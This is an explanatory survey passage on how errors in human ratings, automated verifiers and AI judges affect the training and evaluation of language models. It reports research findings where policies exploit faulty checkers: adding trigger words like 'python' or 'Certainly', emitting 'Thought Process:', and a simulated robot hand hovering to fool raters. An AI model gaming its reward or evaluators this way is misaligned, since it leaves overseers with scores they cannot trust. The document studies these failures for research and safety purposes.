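Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), draws a much stronger conclusion from labellers' shared errors. In item 20 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers from advanced AI, he argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best prediction of their ratings includes those errors. A system that learned the ratings perfectly would learn that some bad outcomes get high scores. He thinks the result would be fatal if the system were powerful enough to maximize those scores.

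One reply is that biased ratings should make an AI system only slightly worse, because neural networks can learn despite many wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognize handwritten digits after adding 100 random labels for every correct one. The networks still got more than 90% of new digits right.

This reply is limited because it depends on the errors being spread across the wrong answers. If a hundred random labels are added to each correct one, each of the ten digits gets about ten random labels, so the correct digit has about 11 of the 101 labels and every other digit has about 10. The right answer is still the most common one, and with enough examples a network can detect the difference. But if most labellers mistook a certain style of 7 for a 1, the network would learn to call it a 1, and more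 labels from the same people would not help.

As with majority votes, the right answer has to win for each kind of case. Suppose one group of labellers is right 60% of the time on every kind of pair. Another is right on 90% of ordinary pairs, but on only 40% of those in which the worse response flatters the user, which make up 5% of all pairs. The second group is right 87.5% of the time overall. Yet given enough labels from the first group, a reward model that can recognize flattery would rank every kind of pair correctly, while the second group's labels would teach it to prefer the worse response when that response flatters the user. A policy trained with this second reward model would learn to flatter more often, so a mistake that affected few of the original pairs could affect many of the policy's responses.

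Researchers have seen policies exploit such mistakes. In a 2017 experiment at OpenAI, a simulated robot hand trained on human ratings learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. The biases Fein and colleagues measured also support Yudkowsky's premise that learned rewards contain regular, predictable errors.

Predictable errors in human ratings may not be fatal. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* is an online dialogue about item 20 of Eliezer Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities". One participant asks why a reward model that is slightly wrong in a predictable direction would cause catastrophe rather than just some loss of value. The other answers that small errors are fine if the reward is approximately right everywhere, but that human ratings are sometimes wildly wrong. The first participant accepts that large errors are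 dangerous, but points out that ratings also reinforce much good behaviour, and that some situations may be too unlikely to matter.

Defenders of current methods add that RLHF starts from a model that has already learned from vast amounts of human text, and that developers penalize the policy for moving far from that model. The early part of the overoptimization curve shows that modest optimization of an imperfect reward improves responses. Yudkowsky's conclusion assumes a system that maximizes its reward perfectly, which is a much stronger condition than modest optimization.

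Shang and colleagues' result on improbable responses gives the defenders some support, but only for limited training. The initial probability that their proof allows for wrongly scored responses shrinks exponentially with training time. The proof also assumes a fixed upper limit on rewards, so it does not cover the heavy-tailed errors that let a policy raise its score enormously through very rare outputs.

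## Training on faulty checkers: random, one-sided and exploitable errors

In mathematics and programming, developers can often replace a learned reward model with a *verifier*, which marks each output right or wrong. It may compare the final answer with an answer key, run a program on a set of tests, or use another language model to judge the output. Verifiers also make mistakes, and the balance between false negatives (right answers marked wrong) and false positives (wrong answers marked right) varies by type of verifier. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, while a language-model verifier had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives.

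Training usually uses the method that He and colleagues adapted for confidence targets, which scores each answer by its reward minus the average reward for a group of answers to the same question. Here each reward is 1 or 0. If two of eight answers earn a 1, the average is 0.25, so those two score +0.75 and the other six score −0.25. If all eight earn the same reward, they all score zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

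### Why random errors mostly slow training down

Suppose the verifier's mistakes are random. It accepts a wrong answer with probability FPR (the false positive rate) and rejects a right one with probability FNR (the false negative rate), whatever else the answer contains. A right answer then earns 1 − FNR on average, and a wrong one earns FPR. If a share c of the policy's answers are right, the average reward is

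c(1 − FNR) + (1 − c)FPR = FPR + cJ,

where

J = 1 − FPR − FNR.

Subtracting this average leaves J(1 − c) for a right answer and −Jc for a wrong one. With a perfect verifier, these would be 1 − c and −c. Random errors therefore multiply the learning signal by J, which statisticians call Youden's index. J is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often, and negative for one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Only the sum of the two error rates affects J, so it doesn't matter whether they are equal.

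Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed the effect of many such updates. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, but more slowly than with a perfect verifier. If J is zero, the policy drifts, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on about 10,000 Python problems and corrupted the test verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of held-out problems before training. The table gives averages over five runs.

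| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.0 | 13.4% |
| 60% | 50% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The order matches the theory, and training with a verifier whose J was only slightly below zero wiped out nearly all the model's ability. The theory also predicts that every verifier with a positive J leads to the same final accuracy. These runs can't confirm that, because they stopped after 1,410 steps, when their accuracies were still far apart.

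At J = 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports the same pattern at lower error rates. A 10% false positive rate reduced a model's average score on six benchmarks from 48.4 to 46.8, while a 10% false negative rate reduced it to 47.8.

A likely reason is the division by the group's standard deviation, the step that He and colleagues removed. This division makes the gap between right and wrong answers J/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. On a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, with 70% false negatives, only about 4% of answers earn a reward, so σ is 0.19 and the gap is 1.56. With 70% false positives, about 74% earn one, so σ is 0.44 and the gap is 0.68. False positives leave the larger gap once the policy is right more than half the time, but this model's average accuracy never came close to that.

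A verifier with 35% of each kind of error would be worse than either lopsided one. It also has J = 0.3, but its rewards vary more, whatever the policy's accuracy, so its gap in this example is 0.62, the smallest of the three. Training methods that skip the division would show no such difference on average.

### Why studies of noisy rewards disagree

Some experiments suggest that training tolerates a great deal of error. In a 2025 study that Gupta and Joshi summarize, Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves J at only 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems and sometimes inverted the test results for a whole group of answers. The model's score stayed within 1 percentage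 point of normal training with up to 20% of groups inverted, was about 2 points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The 95% interval for the 20% case includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

Other experiments found that errors in training data do serious harm. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined a dataset that earlier researchers had used to argue that models can learn from entirely wrong answer keys. At least 16% of the answers labelled wrong were correct, because either the original key listed only one of several valid answers or the checker had missed an equivalent form. Zhu and Kang removed these and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the rest. It scored 8 to 10 points lower than after training on correct answers, and no better than when they rewarded any answer in the right format. They also checked 600 examples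 from a dataset of database queries and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the uncorrected examples were 5–12% less accurate.

The type of noise explains much of the disagreement. Plesner and colleagues drew new errors each time a question came up, so they could average out. A wrong answer key rejects the correct answer every time and keeps rewarding the same wrong one. In Zhu and Kang's mathematics data, the wrong answers came from the model itself, so the policy could already produce them.

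Random errors can affect individual results or a whole group at once. Inverting a whole group reverses every comparison in it. If this happens with probability p, the average signal is the correct one multiplied by (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, which is J again. Flipping individual results scrambles the comparisons. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping 10% of individual results lowered the best scores of two models by 3 to 5 points, while inverting 10% of whole groups lowered them by less than 1 point. Most of the figures for individual flips come from one or two runs. Shared errors did less damage here than independent ones, although in a panel of judges they are the harmful kind.

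The same fact means that their experiment cannot show whether false positives or false negatives are worse. When they varied the two rates separately, they made one random draw for all the right answers in a group and another for all the wrong ones. If only one draw produces an error, every answer earns the same reward and the model learns nothing from the group. If both do, the group's rewards are inverted. Swapping the two rates leaves the probabilities of these outcomes unchanged.

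Models also differ in how well they tolerate faulty rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv and colleagues' study when 30% of rewards were flipped, although J = 0.4 predicts only slower learning. Qwen models, however, can improve even when rewards carry no information. Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. The Qwen model may have seen the test during its original training, since it could reconstruct 54.6% of the questions from the first 60% of their text. Lv and colleagues' 72.0% comes from a closely related model on the same benchmark, so it is weaker evidence of tolerance than it appears.

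The training setup can turn a delay into a permanent loss. Rad and colleagues show that, with the usual penalty for moving far from its original behaviour, the policy settles at an accuracy that depends on J, so extra training cannot close the gap. Gupta and Joshi report that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points in one study with such a penalty and a fixed amount of training. Part of that loss may have come from leaving out a common safeguard that limits the size of each update, because restoring it in a short test recovered about 6 points.

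### Delay, plateau and collapse

A verifier that measures the wrong thing can do more harm than one that is often wrong at random. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports no measurable loss from flipping 10% of the verdicts on a small model's answers. When the reward depended only on the answer's format, two runs kept 30% and 16% of the possible gain.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random checker errors with systematic ones. They asked models to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can check such sums exactly, so the researchers could insert faults into the checker and still track the model's true accuracy. They trained two open models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. At every step, the model gave four answers to each of 64 questions. The table shows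 how often each trained model answered new questions correctly on the first attempt.

| Fault in the verifier | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
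| Accepts wrong answers within 100% of the truth | 66.9% | 50.8% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| *Before training* | 20.6% | 16.2% |

In a *delay*, accuracy rises more slowly but ends up near its normal level. Random errors mostly had this effect, although OLMo was still 13.5 points behind when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. Systematic false negatives also caused delays, because a policy can learn to avoid whatever the verifier wrongly rejects. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo added repeated English words that got past the language detector, and both then got better at arithmetic.

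In a *plateau*, accuracy rises but levels off well below normal, as it did when the verifier accepted near misses. By about step 50 the verifier was accepting almost every wrong answer, so whole groups earned the same reward and the learning signal largely disappeared. In a *collapse*, accuracy falls, as it did when the verifier accepted anything containing "python".

A larger OLMo model with 32 billion parameters showed the same three outcomes. Systematic false positives are more dangerous than systematic false negatives because the policy gets more reward by triggering false positives and avoiding false negatives.

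### Accepting wrong answers on one side of the truth

The verifier that accepts near misses is symmetric in that it accepts wrong answers equally far above and below the truth, though all its mistakes are false positives. Egashira and colleagues cut the accepted interval in half, keeping only the part above the truth or the part below it. The one-sided verifier made only mistakes that the symmetric one would also have made, and it began training with a lower false positive rate.

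Training still went worse than with the symmetric interval. The false positive rate again rose to nearly 100%, but the policies ended up less accurate, especially OLMo. In the worst cases, accuracy collapsed, whereas with the symmetric verifier it had only plateaued. Egashira and colleagues show this comparison as training curves, without final scores.

They suggest that the one-sided verifier pushes the policy towards over- or underestimating. Suppose the true answer is 80 and the policy's answers are normally distributed around the value it aims for, with a standard deviation of 2. A symmetric verifier that accepts anything from 72 to 88 rewards a policy aiming at 80 practically every time and one aiming at 84 about 98% of the time, so the policy has almost nothing to gain from becoming more precise. A one-sided verifier that accepts 80 to 88 rewards the policy aiming at 80 only half the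 time but the one aiming at 84 about 95% of the time, so the policy gains by becoming biased.

A language model doing a sum does not aim at a value in quite this way, and either verifier gives an exact answer the full reward. The model therefore has an incentive to move away from the true answer only while its policy is imprecise. But both models were wrong about four times in five at the start, so they had plenty of time to learn the wrong habit.

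This is unusually direct evidence for preferring balanced errors to fewer errors. Both intervals extended equally far from the true value, so smaller mistakes don't explain the symmetric verifier's better result. The difference in width probably doesn't explain it either, because shrinking the symmetric interval from 100% to 10% of the true value raised final accuracy by only 2 to 4 points.

It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere. The task was artificial, the researchers designed the fault themselves, and the effect was much stronger in one model than in the other. The symmetric verifier also lowered Qwen's score by 16 to 19 points and OLMo's by 39 to 43. A third model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had already learned to follow instructions, and it collapsed even with the symmetric verifier unless the verifier accepted only answers within 0.01% of the truth. Egashira and colleagues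 think this model could already get close to the right answer, so rewarding near misses taught it little. A developer who had to choose between the two should pick the symmetric verifier, but an exact check would be much better than either.

### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

Both trigger words earned an undeserved reward every time, but the policy used them differently. With "python", it wrote something resembling a program and made up its output, which was usually wrong, instead of just adding the word to a normal answer. With "Certainly", it opened with the word and then did most of the sums correctly. Once every answer began that way, every answer earned a reward and the policy stopped improving, but nothing pushed it towards worse arithmetic.

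Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with *conditional advantage*. An answer's true advantage, A*, is the reward a perfect verifier would give it, minus the group's average and divided by the group's standard deviation. For a trigger t, let S be the set of answers that contain it. Then

C(t) = (sum of A* over the answers in S) / (number of answers in S).

For example, if two of four answers are right, the right ones have a true advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A phrase that appears in both right answers and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage of (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. A negative value means answers containing the phrase tend to be worse than average.

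They then trained OLMo 51 more times, each time with a verifier that accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. All the phrases appeared in 5–15% of the original model's answers. These four illustrate the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
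| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases that tended to appear with right answers spread and caused a plateau, while a frequent phrase that tended to appear with wrong answers caused a collapse. When the verifier rewarded "reason step by", the model came to repeat its instructions instead of solving the problem. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was less common, and it faded as the policy learned to do the arithmetic.

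The same verifier fault can ruin training for one policy without harming another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it was unharmed by the verifier that wrongly rewarded that word and ruined the other two models. Accepting wrong answers of a certain length usually only delayed training, because this fault was hard to trigger and the policies mostly failed to hit that length reliably. The policies also did not learn to exploit "python" when it earned an undeserved reward only half the time.

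Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step was enough to overcome most of the plateau, but preventing the "python" collapse required one on every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

Other studies find that the number of errors poorly predicts the damage. In *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), two repairs to a verifier removed the same number of errors, but the resulting policies differed by up to 38 points in true accuracy. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes seven verifiers, each with a fault at a different stage. One overly generous verifier lowered the true reward in every repeated run, and policies exploited a second one even more.

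Policies have found exploitable errors that researchers did not plant. Gupta and Joshi describe a language model judge that tended to accept phrases that usually introduce reasoning. A policy trained on its verdicts ended up producing only the phrase "Thought Process:" in 94% of its outputs. When Plesner and colleagues replaced their program tests with a small language model, the policy's true score peaked early at 0.704 and then fell, while its reward from the judge kept rising. With a larger judge, the true score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 reached with real tests. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct programs, but the programs the small judge accepted were less likely to be correct. Each result comes from a single run.

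The theory of J does not cover errors like these, because the false positive rate changes as the policy learns. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) begins to fill this gap by working out when training on a fixed, faulty verifier raises reward but lowers correctness.

### False positives in real test suites

Systematic false positives don't always spread. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared two sets of tests for the same Python problems. The original set has about three tests per problem and lets some wrong programs through, while the larger set has about 105 per problem. Zhang trained a small coding model on 250 problems with each set, using five runs of 400 steps, then scored the models on 292 new problems with the larger set.

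Training reward was 8.4 points higher with the original tests, but the models trained on them scored only 0.2 points lower on the new problems. The upper confidence bound on this gap was 0.75 points, half the margin that Zhang had set in advance as acceptable. Two other small models also stayed within the margin.

The original tests still passed many wrong programs. On problems where those tests were known to leak, about 46% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set of tests, compared with 2% on other problems. Zhang checked all 2,821 false positives from the first model and confirmed that about 48% were wrong programs. Many of the rest failed because of flaws in the larger set.

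However, the policy did not learn to produce more wrong programs that passed the tests. Their share of rewarded programs stayed roughly level throughout training, and the untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. The policy probably did not learn to exploit the tests because a wrong program that passes three tests on one problem does not help with the next. The other fault was also systematic, but the policy could exploit it on every question by adding the word "python".

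Zhang's conclusion covers only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. An exploratory analysis also gives some reason for caution. On new problems whose original tests leaked, the first model did 1.6 points better after training on the larger set of tests, but the other two did not clearly show the same gain. Developers can at least identify the riskier problems before training. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained models and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted which problems would later produce undeserved rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

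### Trusting only a verifier's rejections

Another approach is to stop rewarding the verdicts most likely to be wrong. In *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) call a verifier *one-sided* if its rejections are reliable but its acceptances are not, as is the case for many checks that are easy to run. (This differs from the earlier one-sided interval, which described where the accepted wrong answers lay.) For example, a program that fails a valid test is wrong, but one that passes may still fail on an input nobody tried. On three sets of programming problems, between 20% and 67% of the programs that passed the public tests were wrong. When language models checked their own answers to olympiad mathematics problems, 96–97% of the answers they rejected were wrong, but so were 44–46% of those they accepted.

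Xu and colleagues' method makes rejected answers less likely and never directly rewards accepted ones. Lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others, and a rejection doesn't show which of those are better. The method therefore weights each group by the share of its answers that the verifier accepted, so a group with no accepted answers has no effect. It also lowers a rejected answer's probability less strongly once that answer has become less likely than it was under the original model.

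The results depend on how many attempts a model gets. When Qwen3-4B had 16 attempts at each problem and needed only one to be right, it solved an average of 52.9% across five benchmarks, compared with 48.9% after ordinary training and 46.9% before any training. With a single attempt, ordinary training was clearly better. The table shows the same model's results on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems.

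| Attempts per problem | Before training | Ordinary training | Rejections only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 37.2% | 26.9% |
| 4 | 33.5% | 40.7% | 40.6% |
| 16 | 41.2% | 43.8% | 50.5% |
| 512 | 51.1% | 48.5% | 67.0% |

Ordinary training improved the model's first answer, but with 512 attempts the trained model solved fewer problems than the untrained one. Training only on rejections increased the number of problems the model could solve over many attempts but barely improved its first answer. Rejection-only training also depends on the verifier rejecting enough wrong answers. On the olympiad problems, where the verifier rejected only about 9% of them, the larger Qwen3-8B did slightly better with ordinary training.

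The extra solutions are useful only to someone who can pick the right program out of 512, and a verifier with unreliable acceptances is poorly suited for this. The method therefore makes most sense for a developer who cannot practically run a thorough check during training but will have one when the model is in use. Someone who plans to use the model's first answer would do better with ordinary training, despite its false positives.

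## Detecting errors: what repeated runs show and what they miss

Egashira and colleagues could track every mistake their faulty verifiers made because they had a program that gave the right answer to each sum. Most people who rely on an AI system have no such program, but they can still measure the system's noise by running the same case twice.

If a system's bias is b, its first run is off by b + d₁ and its second by b + d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are the errors specific to each run. The two answers differ by d₁ − d₂, because the correct answer and the bias cancel. If the runs are independent, this difference has twice the variance of a single run. If all the noise in systems A and B is new on each run, two estimates of the same payment will typically differ by $57 for A and $14 for B. The agency can then tell that B is less noisy without knowing what any household should receive. But the typical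 difference for B would still be $14 if B underpaid by $200 instead of $20.

To measure bias, the agency needs some answers it can trust, but not many if the system has little noise. If caseworkers calculate the correct payment for 25 households, B's average error on them will typically be within about $2 of its true bias. Measuring A's bias as precisely would take 400 households. Once the agency has measured a system's bias, it can easily subtract it. Noise is easier to detect than bias, but it is hard to remove from a single decision.

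### Noise audits

An organisation can test its staff in the same way. In a *noise audit*, as Kahneman described it to Nesterak, employees with interchangeable jobs all get the same realistic case, and each gives a precise answer, such as a dollar amount. The auditor measures only how much the answers vary, so nobody has to know the correct one. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, reports that the insurer whose underwriters typically differed by 55% also tested its claims adjusters, who differed by 43%.

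The result of repeated runs depends on what the auditor changes between them. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* of language models distinguishes *repeatability*, or agreement under identical conditions, from *reproducibility*, or agreement when conditions such as the user or the set-up change. The system that overpays tenants and underpays homeowners is perfectly repeatable because it makes the same errors each time it runs under identical conditions.

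Language models often fail even the easier test of giving the same answer each time. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* tested models on four hospital cases on which doctors disagree. Given the same case five times, individual models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time, and different models agreed about as often as expected by chance.

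A model's verdicts can vary between runs even when its deliberate randomness is turned off. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared two models' responses to 50 prompts, ten times each, at a setting meant to make its output as predictable as possible. It still gave mixed verdicts on ten prompts. The same one of the two models won overall in every run, so the noise mattered to anyone who needed a particular verdict but not to someone who needed only the overall winner.

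An auditor can also find some systematic errors without knowing the right answers. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) points out that averaging over repeated trials may not remove an AI judge's preference for whichever response comes first. Swapping the responses exposes this preference, because a judge that picks the first response in both orders must be wrong at least once. This method works only for features that should make no difference and that the auditor thinks to vary. Swapping the order would not expose a judge that favours confident falsehoods in either position.

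### Mistakes that every run repeats

Judging systems by their consistency can favour the worse one. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* put 45 medical cases to each model ten times:

| Model | Right every time | Right sometimes | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 18 cases | 5 cases | 22 cases |
| o4-mini-high | 21 cases | 20 cases | 4 cases |

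The older model is far more consistent, mainly because it gets 22 cases wrong every time. But newer models are not always less consistent. On each case, gpt-4.5-preview was either always right or always wrong.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examined such repeated mistakes in answers to short factual questions. It called an error *self-consistent* if a model's standard answer was wrong and 15 further samples all meant the same thing. Among nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

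Tan and colleagues then tried to detect both kinds of error. One common method samples several answers and treats disagreement among them as a sign of error. Its AUROC was 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent errors but only 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent ones (0.5 is chance). Self-consistent errors are defined by agreement among the samples, which partly explains the low score. A more informative result is that classifiers trained on the model's internal activity also did worse on self-consistent errors, scoring 0.75 to 0.86, compared with 0.86 to 0.96 on inconsistent ones.

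Adding evidence from a second model's internal activity raised the last range to 0.81–0.93. The larger Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This is compatible with the strong correlations between models' errors described earlier because the two figures measure different things. The 9.6% is a share of all the questions Qwen consistently got wrong, including those Llama got right, and it doesn't count questions on which Llama's answers varied as shared errors.

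### Correcting a judge's score

Once an evaluator has measured a bias, removing it from an average takes one line of algebra. Developers often report the share of a model's answers that an AI judge marks right. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, as in an example from Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. If a share θ of the answers are right, the judge accepts on average

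p = 0.9θ + 0.3(1 − θ) = 0.3 + 0.6θ.

The 0.6 is the judge's Youden's index, J. The raw score p is too high when θ is below 75% and too low when θ is above it. At 75%, false positives and false negatives cancel out. The raw score also understates differences, so two models whose accuracy differs by 20 points appear to differ by 12.

Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

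θ = (p − FPR)/J.

Suppose people label 200 of a model's answers and find 100 right and 100 wrong. The judge accepts 90 of the right ones and 30 of the wrong ones, so the developer estimates an FPR of 0.3 and a J of 0.6. On another 10,000 answers from the same model, the judge accepts 60%. The corrected accuracy is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.6 = 50%, ten points below the raw score.

This estimate is less precise than 10,000 verdicts might suggest. With n verdicts, and with m₀ wrong and m₁ right answers in the labelled sample, its variance is approximately

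[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ²FNR(1 − FNR)/m₁]/J².

In the example, the 95% margin of error is about 9 points, nearly all of it due to the small labelled sample. If those 200 answers were a random sample of the model's output, the labels alone would also have given an accuracy estimate of 50%, with a margin of only 7 points. The correction helps more when the judge is more accurate. If the judge made each kind of error 5% of the time, the margin would be about 3.5 points.

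*PPI++* uses both sources of information. It starts from the accuracy in the labelled sample and adds a fraction of the difference between the judge's acceptance rates on the full set and on the sample. With the original judge, this would reduce the margin to about 5.5 points. But PPI++ needs labelled answers from each model under test, while the Rogan–Gladen correction can reuse one set of labels for many models if the judge makes each kind of error at the same rate for all of them.

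### When the correction fails

The correction can go badly wrong when the labelled sample contains few examples of one kind. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether recommended titles existed in a catalogue. For a film catalogue, the labelled sample included only three missing titles, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

Even a good judge can run into this problem when what it counts is rare. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers were similar. On 164 pairs that people had labelled, it recognized 61 of the 70 similar ones and wrongly accepted 3 of the other 94. Three mistakes are too few to estimate the false positive rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. If the model called 10% of a large set similar,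 the share corrected for its errors would be about 8%, but it could be as low as 1% or as high as 10%.

A weak judge magnifies errors in the raw score because the formula divides by J. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that J must not be zero, but small values are also a problem. If J is 0.1, an error of 1 point in the raw score becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected one.

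Comparing models is even riskier. Suppose two models are each right half the time, but one writes more persuasively, so the judge accepts 40% of its wrong answers and 30% of the other's. The persuasive model's raw score is 5 points higher. Correcting both scores with the judge's error rates for the other model widens this false lead to 8 points, or to 25 points if J is 0.2.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a set of biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's.

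| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result much worse, and the result still looked statistically convincing. PPI++ was the only method to identify the better model, but it overstated the lead. Fiedler recommends checking J for each model first, which would have given a clear warning here. On mathematics questions, however, the difference in J was small enough to be due to chance, and the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was really 0.3 points ahead.

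The labels can also be wrong. In the recommender study, the labelling form showed people the judge's verdict, which would have made them more likely to agree with it and made the judge look more accurate. *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* found enough noise in the labels of two tests to change the measured performance of both people and ChatGPT, often by statistically significant margins.

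Correcting for bias fixes only the average. The recommender judge made 8 false positives and 16 false negatives, which partly cancelled to leave a net bias of −4 points. Adding 4 points to the rate would not identify the 24 wrong verdicts.

### Error-incoherence

Where the right answers are known, repeated runs can show how much of a model's error is bias and how much is variance. *The Hot Mess of AI*, which came out in January 2026, used this split to ask whether more capable AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. It defines *error-incoherence* as

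(sum of variance over all questions)/(sum of total error over all questions).

An error-incoherence of 0 means that the model makes the same mistakes in every run, and 1 means that all of its error comes from variance. Bias here is the error of the model's average answer to a given question. The system that favours tenants would therefore have an error-incoherence of 0.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, which were current in mid-2025. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about safety-related behaviour, such as whether a model expresses a wish to survive. They generally drew at least 30 samples per question. For the software repairs, they recorded which tests each attempt passed and measured the attempt's squared distance from passing them all.

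Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions, across all tasks and models. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers split each question's runs at the median length. The longer runs were much more incoherent, although the two groups were about equally accurate. This rules out differences between questions, but it doesn't show that long reasoning causes erratic errors, since a run may grow long because it has already gone wrong. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4.

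The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a step-by-step search for the minimum of a mathematical function. Bias and variance both fell as these models grew, but bias fell faster.

A model can become less noisy even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.02 and variance falls from 0.10 to 0.08. Total error falls from 0.40 to 0.10, but error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rises from 25% to 80%.

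The apparent conflict with Tan and colleagues' finding that larger models keep making self-consistent errors may come from the type of question. They used short factual questions, which are probably more like the easy questions in the Qwen3 experiment, where errors also became more consistent with size. The kind of errors that remain may depend more on the task than on the model's size.

### Objections to the measure

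*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical blog post, objects that this measure does not match what people normally mean by incoherence. By this measure, a broken model that always gives the same answer would be perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely incoherent, but according to the post, that is no reason to feel reassured about its goals. One of the researchers replied in the comments that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence. The revised summary of *The Hot Mess of AI* says that the measure concerns the composition of errors, not their frequency, and describes its relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

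The post also argues that bias can come from inability, not just a wrong aim. In the imitation experiment, the smallest models erred consistently because they could not follow the search, not because they had a different goal. The paper divides bias into two parts, the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective and the gap between that objective and what developers intended. But the first part still combines inability with a different goal, so the division doesn't answer the objection. The researchers' broader reply is that trends measured in small systems have often extrapolated well to large ones, and they trust such trends more than thought experiments. That reply doesn't establish that they are measuring the right quantity, since a trend in the wrong one could extrapolate just as well.

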